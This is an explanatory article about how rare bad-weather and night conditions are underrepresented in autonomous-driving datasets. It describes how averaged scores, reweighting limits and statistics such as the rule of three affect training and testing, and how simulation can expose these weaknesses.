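# Gaps in AI training data for bad weather and emergencies, and how simulation exposes them before deployment

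## Training coverage, rare conditions and simulated tests

Machine-learning systems that drive cars, assist pilots or forecast the weather learn from recorded examples, most of which come from ordinary days. Fog, floods and emergencies are rare in these recordings or missing entirely. A system can therefore perform well on average but badly in the conditions where mistakes can do serious harm. Engineers try to find such weaknesses before the system goes into service, partly by testing it in simulation, where they can create conditions such as fog at night on demand.

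Object detectors trained only on clear-weather images can miss more people in fog even when their overall scores barely change. An object detector is a neural network that draws a labelled box around each car, bus, truck or person in a camera image. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear-day images, then tested them without further training on images of fog, rain, snow and night. They used mAP50, a score from 0 to 1 that counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined area. In fog, the overall score fell by 3% for the weakest detector and by 0.15% or less for the other four, but the score for people alone fell by 9% to 13% in every detector. The detector YOLOv8m found 54% of the people in the clear test images and 46% of those in the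 foggy ones.

The overall score stayed about the same in fog because it is the unweighted mean of four class scores, and the score for buses went up. In the smallest detector, it rose from 0.54 to 0.66, enough to cancel the losses on people and trucks. The mean therefore hid a loss measured on 238 people behind a gain measured on only 23 buses.

The other conditions lowered the overall score more noticeably, by 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and 50% to 63% at night. Mahin and colleagues attribute these losses to the environment alone, which is a little too strong because the clear images came from one collection and the bad-weather images from another, so the cameras and streets also differed.

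The training distribution is the set of conditions the training examples came from, and how often each occurred. In this case, it included only clear daytime conditions. A coverage gap is a condition that a system meets in use but that is rare or absent in its training data. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the conditions of training and those of use, including a new city or a new camera.

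An edge case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary ones, that a system may handle badly. Ed Olson, who runs the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, gave the technology news outlet Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. A coverage gap is a condition missing from the training data, and either can occur without the other. Rain is common in Seattle, for example, but a detector trained only on images from Phoenix may well have a coverage gap there.

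Developers can also exclude a condition from a system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and hours, in which they intend it to work. A robotaxi whose ODD excludes dense fog doesn't need to drive well in it, but must still recognise when fog forms during a trip and get safely off the road. Developing that ability also requires examples of fog.

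### What the driving datasets contain

Much public research on driving uses the same few datasets, including BDD100K, which consists of 100,000 forty-second videos from the dashboards of American drivers. In *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe the dataset as having large portions of extreme weather, such as snow and rain, and about as many night videos as day ones. But fog is rare in the labelled training images. According to label-file counts in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026), 37,344 of the 69,863 images are tagged "clear" and 130 are tagged "foggy". Only 48 of the foggy images show daytime.

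The validation images, which researchers hold back for testing, cover bad weather no better. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) draws equal-sized test sets for clear, rainy and snowy weather from these 10,000 images. Rain was the scarcest of the three, so each set has 725 images. There were only 13 fog images, too few to test on. These counts are approximate because some BDD100K images are mislabelled. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) includes examples tagged "rainy" that show clear or cloudy weather.

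The nuScenes dataset comes from Boston and Singapore. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, classify 19.4% of its 40,000 annotated frames as rain and 11.6% as night, and give no figure for snow or fog. The rain figure includes any scene with drops on the windshield, even if the rain has stopped.

*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes Waymo Open, a dataset that the robotaxi company Waymo recorded in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. The paper lists 806 day scenes, 102 night scenes and 92 dawn scenes in the training and validation sets, but doesn't break them down by weather. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), most of them at Waymo, report in *SPG* that 99.40% of the frames are dry. The other 0.60% is equivalent to six twenty-second scenes, or two minutes of driving.

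| Dataset | Clear or dry | Rain | Snow | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 53% tagged clear | about 7% | at least 7% | 0.19% | about half |
| nuScenes | not stated | 19.4% | not stated | not stated | 11.6% |
| Waymo Open | 99.4% dry | 0.6% at most | not stated | not stated | 10.2% |

The BDD100K shares for rain and snow are estimates from the validation images. The 53% also understates how much of that dataset shows easy weather, because overcast and partly cloudy skies are tagged separately. The older KITTI and Cityscapes datasets, both mainstays of earlier research, contain no night or rain data, according to a comparison by Caesar and colleagues.

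Climate is part of the explanation. Fog is uncommon in most places, so a dataset built from everyday trips will contain about as much of it as everyday drivers meet. Location adds to this, since one of Waymo's three cities is in a desert. Caesar and colleagues also observe that existing datasets and vehicles concentrate on particular operational design domains. This makes the problem partly circular, because a fleet that stays in the depot when it snows records no snow. Bad weather data also costs more to label, because annotators struggle with objects they can barely make out.

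Deliberate selection can increase the share of rare conditions in a dataset. The nuScenes team picked its 1,000 scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving, partly for variety in weather and light, which may be one reason its share of rain is so much higher than Waymo's. Simply driving more is inefficient. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said at the CES trade show in 2026 that less than 1% of what its fleet records is helpful, as Tech Brew reported. Even counting the gaps is difficult because many public datasets have few or no weather labels, as Weikert, Steup and Mostaghim point out in *Adverse Weather Benchmark Dataset for LiDAR-based 3D Object Recognition and Segmentation*.

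### How an average hides a failure

Suppose that 95% of the frames in a test set are clear and 5% are foggy, with the same number of road users in each frame. A detector finds 90% of them in clear weather and 40% in fog. Its overall score is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 85.5% + 2% = 87.5%.

The detector's overall score of 87.5% is 2.5 points below the expected 90%, a gap that could look like noise or the effect of a slightly harder test set. But in fog, the detector misses 60% of road users instead of 10%. Even if it found none of the road users in fog, its overall score would still be 85.5%.

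The shortfall equals the share of foggy frames multiplied by the loss in fog, so the rarer a condition is, the less a failure in it lowers the overall score. If fog made up 0.19% of frames, as it does in BDD100K's training images, the same detector would score 89.9%.

Averages can also mislead when a developer compares two versions of a system. An update might raise detection in clear weather from 90% to 92% but lower it in fog from 40% to 10%. The overall score would rise from 87.5% to 87.9%, so a team that releases whichever version scores higher would release the one that performs much worse in fog. Separate scores for each condition would expose this, provided that each condition has enough test images to support a score, and thirteen foggy images are too few.

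### Three causes that look alike

A car's failure to brake for a pedestrian in fog has at least three possible causes, and each needs a different fix. The outcome alone does not show what went wrong.

One reason a detector can miss a pedestrian in fog is a coverage gap in its training data. The image contains enough information to find the pedestrian, and a detector trained on foggy examples would have done so. More foggy examples, real or synthetic, should help.

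Another problem is lost signal. Fog scatters light and water on a lens blurs the image, until the sensor records too little of a pedestrian for any detector to work with. More training can't fix this, because the missing information was never recorded. The options are to use a different sensor, drive more slowly or not drive at all.

The remaining possibility is a wrong decision. Driving software must identify what is around the vehicle (perception) and then decide how to respond (planning), and planning can fail even when perception is correct. For example, a car might correctly detect standing water in an underpass and drive in anyway. In Tech Brew, Olson similarly distinguishes perceptual edge cases, which he thinks general-purpose vision algorithms handle fairly well, from cases involving human behaviour, which he considers harder because they require reasoning.

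The effects of poor training coverage and poor signal are hard to separate because bad weather usually brings both. An experiment by Yu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much each contributes, though it tested darkness rather than weather. They trained the same detector on three sets of 30,000 BDD100K images: daytime only, non-daytime only, and a random mix. Scores are average precision, from 0 to 100, under a stricter standard than mAP50.

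| Training images | Tested on daytime | Tested on non-daytime |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime only | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Non-daytime only | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The daytime detector lost 7 points on darker images. Adding dark images to the training set recovered at most 2.4 of those points, so perhaps a third of the loss came from poor training coverage. The rest persisted even in detectors with plenty of night training. Lost signal is the obvious explanation for this remaining loss, but night scenes may also contain objects that are harder to detect.

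Results from nuScenes give some support to that caution. Caesar and colleagues found that two camera-based detectors scored 55% and 58% lower, in relative terms, on night scenes than on the whole validation set. A detector using lidar, which measures distances with its own laser pulses, scored 36% lower. Lidar doesn't depend on daylight, so lost signal is unlikely to explain a drop that large. A shortage of night training examples may have contributed. The test itself may also have contributed, because the night scenes contain very few objects and annotators found the poorly visible ones harder to label.

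Xu and colleagues measured how much rain affects lidar. They tested a vehicle detector, trained on Waymo's mostly dry recordings from California and Arizona, on recordings from Kirkland, near Seattle. It scored 56.5 in California and Arizona. In Kirkland it scored 56.0 on dry days and 34.7 in rain, so the change of place made almost no difference but the rain made a large one. An average rainy frame had 42,800 missing laser points, against about 25,000 in a dry one, and vehicles received around 27% fewer points each.

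Xu and colleagues name the missing points as the root cause, which suggests lost signal, but part of the loss was evidently a training problem. They trained a second network to fill holes in lidar scans, using dry scans with a quarter of the occupied cells blanked out. Adding this network significantly improved detection on the Kirkland data, although the lidar had recorded nothing extra. Training on incomplete scans had therefore made it possible to recover some of what the rain removed.

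A wrong decision is easier to identify, at least in principle. If the software logs the objects it detects, an engineer can check whether it had detected the pedestrian before the car failed to brake. This check is harder with software that uses a single network from sensor to steering, which may not keep such a log. Either way, a detection score on labelled images can't reveal a wrong decision, because it doesn't measure how the car responds to what it detects.

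### What a simulated test consists of

A simulated test consists of a scenario, a simulator, a system under test and a pass criterion. The scenario specifies what happens. For example, a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h in fog. The simulator calculates what the car's sensors would record and how the car and everyone else would move. The system under test may be the complete driving software or one component, such as the detector. The pass criterion defines success, which in this example could be that the car stops without touching the pedestrian.

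Such a test can measure whether the car detects the pedestrian early enough to stop, which a detection score can't. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and a processing delay of half a second adds another 7. That leaves 7 metres to spare, which the car covers in half a second. If fog delays the first detection by longer than that, the car fails the test, even if it detects the pedestrian in every later frame. The test requires closed-loop simulation, in which the system's actions change what happens next. Replaying a recording can show that a detection came late, but not how the car would have responded.

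Simulators range from adjustable weather settings to generative models that produce whole scenes, and all of them offer control that road recordings lack. *FogDrive* (2026) is a dataset from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It contains 666 twenty-second drives, half by day and half by night, with one clean and three foggy versions of the camera images. The streets, traffic and camera stay the same across the versions of each drive, so any change in a detector's score is due to the simulated fog. The comparison by Mahin and colleagues could not isolate the effect of real fog in this way. *FogDrive* is a set of recordings, so it is suited to testing perception but not planning. Its fog is also computed and may not resemble real fog, so a good score shows only that a detector can cope with the simulator's version.

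## Why rare conditions are hard to learn and to measure

An average can hide a failure in fog during training, just as it can in a test score. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the training examples. Grouping the examples by condition turns that average into a weighted sum:

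L(θ) = p₁L₁(θ) + p₂L₂(θ) + p₃L₃(θ) + …

Here θ stands for the parameters, each weight p is the share of training examples that show a particular condition, and each L on the right is the average loss within that condition. The weights depend only on how common each condition is, not on how dangerous it is.

Suppose that 99.9% of the training images are clear and 0.1% are foggy, so that fog has a weight of 0.001. The detector's average loss is 0.10 on clear images and 2.0 on foggy ones. Its total loss is

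0.999 × 0.10 + 0.001 × 2.0 = 0.0999 + 0.0020 = 0.1019.

The loss in fog is twenty times as high as in clear weather, but fog contributes only 2% of the total loss. Halving the loss in fog would lower the total by 0.001, the same as cutting the clear-weather loss by 1%, from 0.100 to 0.099.

Training also proceeds in small steps. At each step, the software uses a batch of examples to compute the gradient, which gives the change in each parameter that would reduce the loss fastest. With batches of 32 images, only about 3% of the steps would include a foggy image.

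A large network trained for long enough can often fit both foggy and clear images, even when fog has a low weight. The two conditions compete only if the network must get worse at one to get better at the other. The small number of examples is harder to overcome. In a dataset of 70,000 images, a share of 0.001 is 70 foggy images. A network could memorise all 70 and still miss a pedestrian on a foggy street it wasn't trained on.

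### What reweighting can and cannot do

Developers can give rare examples more influence by multiplying their losses. The standard method is importance weighting, which Kimura and Hino (2024) review in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. It multiplies each example's loss by how common such examples should be, divided by how common they are in the training data. If a developer wants fog to count for 10% of the loss, each foggy image gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.001 = 100 and each clear image a weight of 0.9 / 0.999, or about 0.9. Halving the loss in fog would then lower the total loss by 0.1, more than eliminating the clear-weather loss would.

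But there are still only 70 foggy images. Each now counts as much as 111 clear ones, so one wrong label on a foggy image counts as much as 111 on clear images. Kimura and Hino note that the method gives the right answer on average but is unstable when the sample is small. Developers can soften the weights, for example by taking their square roots, which would reduce a weight of 100 to 10. This makes the results steadier, but the training no longer matches the mix of conditions they wanted.

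If the training set contains no foggy images, reweighting can't help. The weight would be 0.1 / 0, which is undefined, and there would be no loss to multiply by it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) distinguishes two forms of distribution shift. In a subpopulation shift, the same groups appear in training and in use but in different proportions, so there are examples to reweight. Domain generalisation involves environments that are absent from the training data.

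Even when a dataset contains rare examples, giving them more weight can have less effect as training goes on. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 training images of each. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, networks without regularisation (techniques that discourage fitting the training data too closely) behaved much the same whatever their class weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values. The 82% figure used majority votes over nine runs, which probably raised it somewhat.

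This makes sense if a network can classify every training example correctly. Weights determine how heavily training penalizes each mistake, so they lose much of their influence once the network makes no mistakes. Byrd and Lipton drew on earlier theory showing that simple linear networks, under certain conditions, settle on the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of each class. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

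Weighting can still have some effect in large networks. In the same experiments, two common techniques partly restored the effect of weighting: L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. Many object detectors use both. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) also notes that the experiments showing no effect all used one family of loss functions. Other results are discouraging, though. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small student-style replication, found the same fading effect, and *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* cites comparisons on real-world tasks in which reweighting and related methods mostly failed to beat ordinary training.

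Another approach is to focus training on the examples the network currently gets most wrong. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) describes driving software that learns only from the examples in each batch whose loss exceeds a threshold. The software performed significantly better on rare events but somewhat worse on common ones. This method doesn't require weather labels, but it too works only if the data contains rare events.

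### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rare events are hard to learn from even when the data contain some of them, because ordinary events obscure them. They express this argument mathematically in terms of the gradient, which training estimates at each step from a limited number of examples.

Take a single parameter of the network, and let Y be the gradient that one training example gives for it. With n examples, the usual estimate of the true gradient is

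m₁ = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ) / n.

Liu and Feng divide the examples into normal events, A, and critical events, B, such as crashes and near misses. Critical events make up a small share, ρ, of the examples. A second estimate, m₂, sets the gradient of every normal event to zero but still divides by n. Their theorem compares the two estimates under two assumptions.

The first assumption is that the gradients of normal events average out to zero. Individual normal events may push the parameter up or down, but these pushes cancel out over many examples. The two estimates then have the same average, μ, which is the true gradient. They differ in their variance, a measure of how widely an estimate scatters around its average. For a single example, the variances are

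- all events: E[Y²] − μ²
- critical events only: E[Y² × 1_B] − μ²

where E denotes an average over the whole distribution and 1_B equals 1 for a critical event and 0 for a normal one.

The second assumption is that the squared size of a gradient doesn't depend on whether the event is critical. In that case, E[Y² × 1_B] equals ρE[Y²], and the variance of the second estimate is

ρE[Y²] − μ² ≤ ρ(E[Y²] − μ²).

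The right-hand side is ρ times the variance of the first estimate, so using all the events gives a variance at least 1/ρ times as large as using only the critical ones. If critical events make up 1 in 10,000 examples, the variance is at least 10,000 times as large.

Normal events can add enough noise to hide the gradient from rare critical events. Suppose that every normal event pushes a parameter up or down by 1 with equal probability, while every critical event, 1 in 10,000, pushes it up by 1. The true gradient is then 0.0001, but individual examples scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 1. Averaging over 100 million examples would reduce the typical error to the size of the true gradient. If the software set the normal gradients to zero, 10,000 examples would be enough for the same precision, and on average only one of them would be critical.

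The factor of 10,000 thus compares two ways of using the same data. Liu and Feng also write that the variance of the usual estimate grows exponentially with rarity. They define rarity as the number of powers of ten in 1/ρ, so a share of 1 in 10,000 has a rarity of 4, and "exponentially" means only in proportion to 1/ρ. The claim also assumes that the variance of the critical-only estimate doesn't shrink as fast as 1/ρ grows. In the example above it does, so the variance of the usual estimate stays at about 1 however rare the critical events are.

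In that example, the signal gets smaller relative to the noise, as Liu and Feng pointed out in an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022). To reach the precision described above, the usual estimate would need 10,000 examples if critical events occurred at a rate of 1 in 100, and 100 million if the rate were 1 in 10,000. Events that are 100 times rarer therefore require 10,000 times as much data.

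### How realistic the assumptions are

Whether normal events contribute nothing on average depends on the task. Liu and Feng consider a model that learns to steer surrounding traffic into dangerous situations to test an automated car. Uneventful driving contains little information about how to do that. They add that the average contribution of normal events needn't be exactly zero, only far smaller than that of critical events.

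The assumption fits an object detector less well, at least early in training. An untrained detector learns what a pedestrian looks like mainly from clear images, and much of that knowledge should carry over to fog, so the clear images contribute a large and useful gradient. Their gradients average close to zero only once the detector has learned nearly all it can from them.

The second assumption is more plausible at the beginning of training. The parameters then have random values, so the size of a gradient may have little to do with whether an event is critical, as Liu and Feng observe. Later, a detector that works well on clear images but poorly on foggy ones will probably produce larger gradients on the foggy ones, which would reduce the factor. If gradients from critical events were ten times as large as those from normal ones, their squares would be a hundred times as large, and the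 factor of 10,000 would fall to about 100.

For a detector, then, one assumption holds best late in training and the other early, so the full factor of 1/ρ may never apply. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption is strictly required in practice, and the general direction of the result is the same when they hold only roughly. But the paper is a theoretical argument and doesn't measure the effect in a working detector, so the factor of 10,000 is best read as an illustration.

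Deciding which events are critical is also difficult in practice. Liu and Feng argue that crashes alone are not enough, because a system also needs examples in which it avoided one. Near misses provide these examples. In the University of Michigan's *self driving cars near miss driving data can expedite av algorithm training* (2026), a news article about later work by Liu's group, Liu says that near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing. The article reports that a vehicle's safety performance at the university's test track improved by 90% after training on both crashes and near misses. The group has also developed dense deep reinforcement learning, which trains on critical moments and discards the rest.

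Weather complicates the choice further because some rare scenes, such as a foggy street with nobody on it, are harmless. A developer who kept only crashes and near misses could discard most of the foggy scenes in the dataset, even though an uneventful drive through fog may still teach a detector what fog looks like.

According to Liu and Feng, common cases in perception often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, whereas existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. They also point out that the problem gets worse as a system becomes safer, because it produces fewer critical events to learn from.

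### How much a clean record proves

Rare conditions are also hard to test, because a system may meet so few of them that even a perfect record proves little. A simple rule from statistics shows how little. Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time it meets some condition, and that the encounters are independent. The probability of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

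(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for p gives the exact bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which medical researchers use in small trials, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains. When n is large, taking logarithms gives a simpler version. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out, at 95% confidence, a death rate above about 1%. The approximation works well for more than 30 cases.

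With fewer cases, the exact formula is safer. If a detector made no mistakes on BDD100K's 13 foggy validation images, its true failure rate on foggy images could still be as high as 21%.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to road testing. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

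This is the best case, because it assumes no one dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles a fleet would need to estimate its failure rate to within 20%, and how many to show that the rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. The last figure gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
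|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. If the fleet were only 5% safer than human drivers, the requirement would rise to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone before releasing a vehicle.

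The number of years in these estimates depends heavily on fleet size. A fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks and 11 billion in about five years. But those miles are evidence about the software that drove them. A developer that changes the software every few weeks must either restart the count or argue that the old miles still apply.

### Why total mileage says little about rare weather

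All of these figures cover driving in general, so they average over all weather conditions. Evidence about a single condition accumulates much more slowly. Suppose a car encounters a flooded road once every 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives 10 million miles will then encounter about 100 of them. If it handles all of them safely, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/100, so the record is still consistent with a failure rate of 3% per encounter.

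The same bound sounds much more reassuring when stated per mile, as three failures per 10 million miles. A larger fleet driving 100 million miles a year would meet about 1,000 flooded roads and could fail on as many as 30 of them. Lowering the bound to one failure per 1,000 encounters would require about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or 300 million miles of driving.

Dividing the record further weakens the evidence. If half the encounters were at night, the fleet would have 50 clean night-time encounters and an upper bound of about 6% for floods at night. Drug regulators face the same problem when a side effect hasn't appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups of patients, such as one age group, and that the bound is higher because the subgroup has fewer people.

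The calculation assumes that encounters are independent, but encounters with floods often aren't. One storm can flood several roads at once, and many cars may reach the same flooded underpass within an hour. If the 100 encounters came from ten storms, and all the cars in each storm would have either coped or failed together, the record would amount to ten trials and the upper bound would be 26%.

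What counts as an encounter also matters. A company that suspends its service during heavy rain will record few encounters with flooded roads, however many miles it drives. If it records none, the upper bound on its failure rate on flooded roads is 100%, because its other miles provide no evidence about floods.

These bounds are easy to misread as estimates. A clean record of 100 encounters means that the data can't confidently rule out a 3% failure rate, not that the system probably fails that often. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against using such upper bounds as a cautious input to further decisions. It recommends Bayesian analysis, which combines the record with other knowledge and keeps the whole range of plausible rates. For example, if the same software had already handled deep puddles and closed roads well, an engineer could reasonably expect a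 failure rate far below 3% in floods.

This advice is sensible but helps least where a coverage gap is likely. If the training data contained no floods, good performance on dry roads is weak evidence about performance on flooded ones. An engineer would have little basis for choosing a starting estimate, and with only a few encounters with floods to correct it, that estimate would largely determine the result.

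Simulation and track tests can supply many more encounters. Importance sampling can use these tests to estimate real-world failure rates by drawing rare cases more often than they occur and then weighting the results to correct for this. A thousand simulated floods can tighten the bound on the failure rate in simulation, but that bound is relevant to real roads only if the simulator is realistic.

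### Whether broad pretraining fills the gaps

Rare conditions may be easier to learn than described so far for models trained on much more than driving data. Developers increasingly start with a model pretrained on a large and varied collection of images or text, then train it further on a specific task. The pretraining data may include descriptions of cars stalling in deep water and thousands of photographs of floods, so floods could be missing from the driving data without being new to the model.

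Liu and Feng list better generalisation and reasoning as one possible way to overcome the curse of rarity, noting that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours. They consider large language models promising sources of such reasoning, along with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, but they warn that these models can produce false information.

The comparison with people gives less support to small datasets than it might seem, because a learner driver has already spent years looking at fog, rain and standing water, and knows that water can be deeper than it looks. Those hundred hours therefore follow a very broad form of pretraining. This supports the idea that general experience can make up for missing driving experience, but not that a model can do without any experience of these conditions.

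In the weighted sum at the start of this section, each condition has its own loss term, but every term depends on the same parameters. What a network learns about people from clear images can therefore lower its loss in fog, even if fog has a weight of zero. Experiments are needed to measure how much.

A good test for a condition such as fog would compare three models on real foggy roads. The first would be trained from scratch on driving data with every foggy example removed. The second would be trained on the same data after broad pretraining. The third would have the same pretraining, but its driving data would include the foggy examples. Its results would show how well a detector can do with the signal that fog leaves in the image, so that researchers don't mistake lost signal for a failure to generalise.

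Suppose the first model finds 40% of pedestrians in fog, the pretrained model 65%, and the model trained with foggy driving data 70%. Pretraining would then have closed 25 points of the 30-point gap. If the pretrained model found only 45%, most of the gap would remain, and collecting foggy driving data would still be worthwhile. All three models should perform about equally well in clear weather, since otherwise the pretrained one might be a better detector in all conditions.

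A further version would remove foggy pictures from the pretraining data too. If the advantage disappeared, the model had relied on those pictures. The advantage would still be useful to a developer, but the result would suggest that pretraining helps mainly with conditions that people often photograph or describe, and less with an unusual combination such as a flooded underpass at night with a stalled car in it. If most of the advantage remained, the case that the model generalises would be much stronger.

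The experiment would also need closed-loop tests, because detection scores can't show whether pretraining improves the car's decisions.

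## Experiments that keep bad weather out of the training data

The most direct way to study a coverage gap is to leave a condition out of the training data and test the model on it. If researchers then add the missing examples and retrain the model, the improvement shows how much of the failure came from the gap.

Mahin and colleagues carried out the first half of such an experiment for driving. They trained five detectors on clear-day American images from BDD100K and tested them on bad-weather images from ACDC, a Swiss dataset. Overall mAP50 fell least in fog and most at night, but the losses varied widely between kinds of road user. The table gives the range across the five detectors, with the number of objects in the test images in brackets.

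| | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0–11% (2,134) | 6–15% (7,197) | 0–0.5% (2,371) | 22–34% (2,000) |
| People | 9–13% (238) | 21–27% (1,826) | 1–11% (778) | 35–49% (829) |
| Trucks | 0–12% (401) | 2–39% (553) | 24–40% (173) | 73–91% (22) |
| Buses | 0% (23) | 51–68% (200) | 45–66% (68) | 77–88% (57) |

The study counts every improvement as a loss of zero, so a reported zero can mean that performance improved, as it did on buses in fog.

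The number of training examples fits the differences between classes in snow and at night better than object size does. The training images contain 139,549 cars, 16,784 people, 7,424 trucks and 2,732 buses, which is close to their order from smallest to largest loss at night. A detector trained on few buses by day may not have learned enough to recognize them in the dark. Mahin and colleagues suggest that cars hold up well because they are large and have a distinctive shape, but buses and trucks are larger and did much worse in both conditions.

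Some of these losses were measured on very few objects. Each of the three YOLO detectors found 5 of the 22 trucks at night, or 23%. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 8% to 45%. The same detectors found 50% to 59% of trucks in clear weather, so the loss is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The overall score gives each class equal weight, so those 22 trucks and 57 buses determine half of the night result. Averaging only cars and people, which make up 2,829 of the 2,908 objects, gives a loss of 27% to 39% instead of 50% to 63%. Equal weighting, which hid a loss in fog, therefore exaggerates the loss at night.

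### What the fog score leaves out

The overall loss in fog is small partly because scores for buses rose. Another limitation of the test is its baseline. The detectors' clear-weather scores come from American streets, and the clear images average 13 labelled road users each, compared with fewer than 6 in the foggy images. Emptier streets tend to have fewer distant or half-hidden road users, which are the hardest to detect, so easier scenes may have offset part of the effect of the fog.

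The labels may also leave out the people most hidden by fog. In *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), annotators first labelled what they could identify in the bad-weather image alone, then filled in the rest using the original video and a clear-weather image of the same place. The clear image helps with buildings and kerbs but not with pedestrians, because it comes from another drive, when other people were on the street. If annotators couldn't find a pedestrian in the video either, they left those pixels unlabelled, so a detector that missed this person would lose no points.

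Then there is the density of the fog, which Mahin and colleagues don't break down. They give one score for all 490 foggy images. Fog reduces contrast exponentially with distance, and meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which a dark object keeps 5% of its contrast. If visibility is 200 metres, a pedestrian 30 metres away keeps

0.05^(30/200) = 64%

of their contrast. At a visibility of 50 metres, the figure is 0.05^(30/50), or 17%. A detector could cope well with the first and fail in the second, and a test set with mostly light fog would barely register the failure.

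The rain results are hard to interpret for a different reason. Sakaridis and colleagues published labels for 500 rainy images and withheld another 500 for official testing. Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rainy images without explaining where the others came from, so the rain set may differ from the rest in more than weather.

### Confidence in the dark

A detector attaches a confidence score to each box it draws, and driving software can be more cautious when the score is low. The scores are only useful for this if they are accurate. Mahin and colleagues measured their accuracy with expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of boxes that are correct. If the boxes with 80% confidence are correct 75% of the time, that group has an error of 0.05.

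The YOLO detectors had errors of about 0.02 or less in every condition, and slightly smaller errors in bad weather than in clear weather. The other two detectors did much worse. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night.

The YOLO calibration result covers only the boxes that the detector draws, so it is less reassuring than it looks. At night, 78% of the boxes that YOLOv8m drew around people were correct, up from 74% in clear weather, but it found only 32% of the people, down from 54%. It missed about 566 of the 829 people in the night images. Because a missed person has no box and therefore no confidence score, the rest of the driving software gets no warning from the detector, however well calibrated it is.

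### Putting the bad weather back

ACDC was also designed for testing models in bad weather and darkness. Sakaridis and colleagues drove each route twice, once in fog, rain, snow or darkness and once on a clear day, and used GPS readings to match the images. The 4,006 labelled images are split almost equally among the four conditions. The paired images show the same place, but the camera position sometimes differs. The camera was in front of the windshield at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow.

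The ideal test would run one model on both images of each pair, which would rule out differences between countries as the cause of a difference in scores. The 2021 paper doesn't include this test and describes labels only for the bad-weather images. It does show how much performance recovers after training on real bad weather.

The task is semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the network and the correct answer assign to that class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The overall score is the mean over 19 classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Sakaridis and colleagues first tested a version of DeepLabv3+, a widely used network, trained on the clear-weather dataset Cityscapes. They then trained a separate version for each of four conditions, using 400 ACDC images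 per condition, and tested each version on all four.

| Tested on | Trained on clear weather | Trained on the most helpful other condition | Trained on the same condition | Same, with credit for unreadable pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 65.2 (rain) | 68.7 | 73.1 |
| Night | 25.0 | 46.0 (rain) | 59.2 | 67.1 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 69.3 (snow) | 73.5 | 75.0 |
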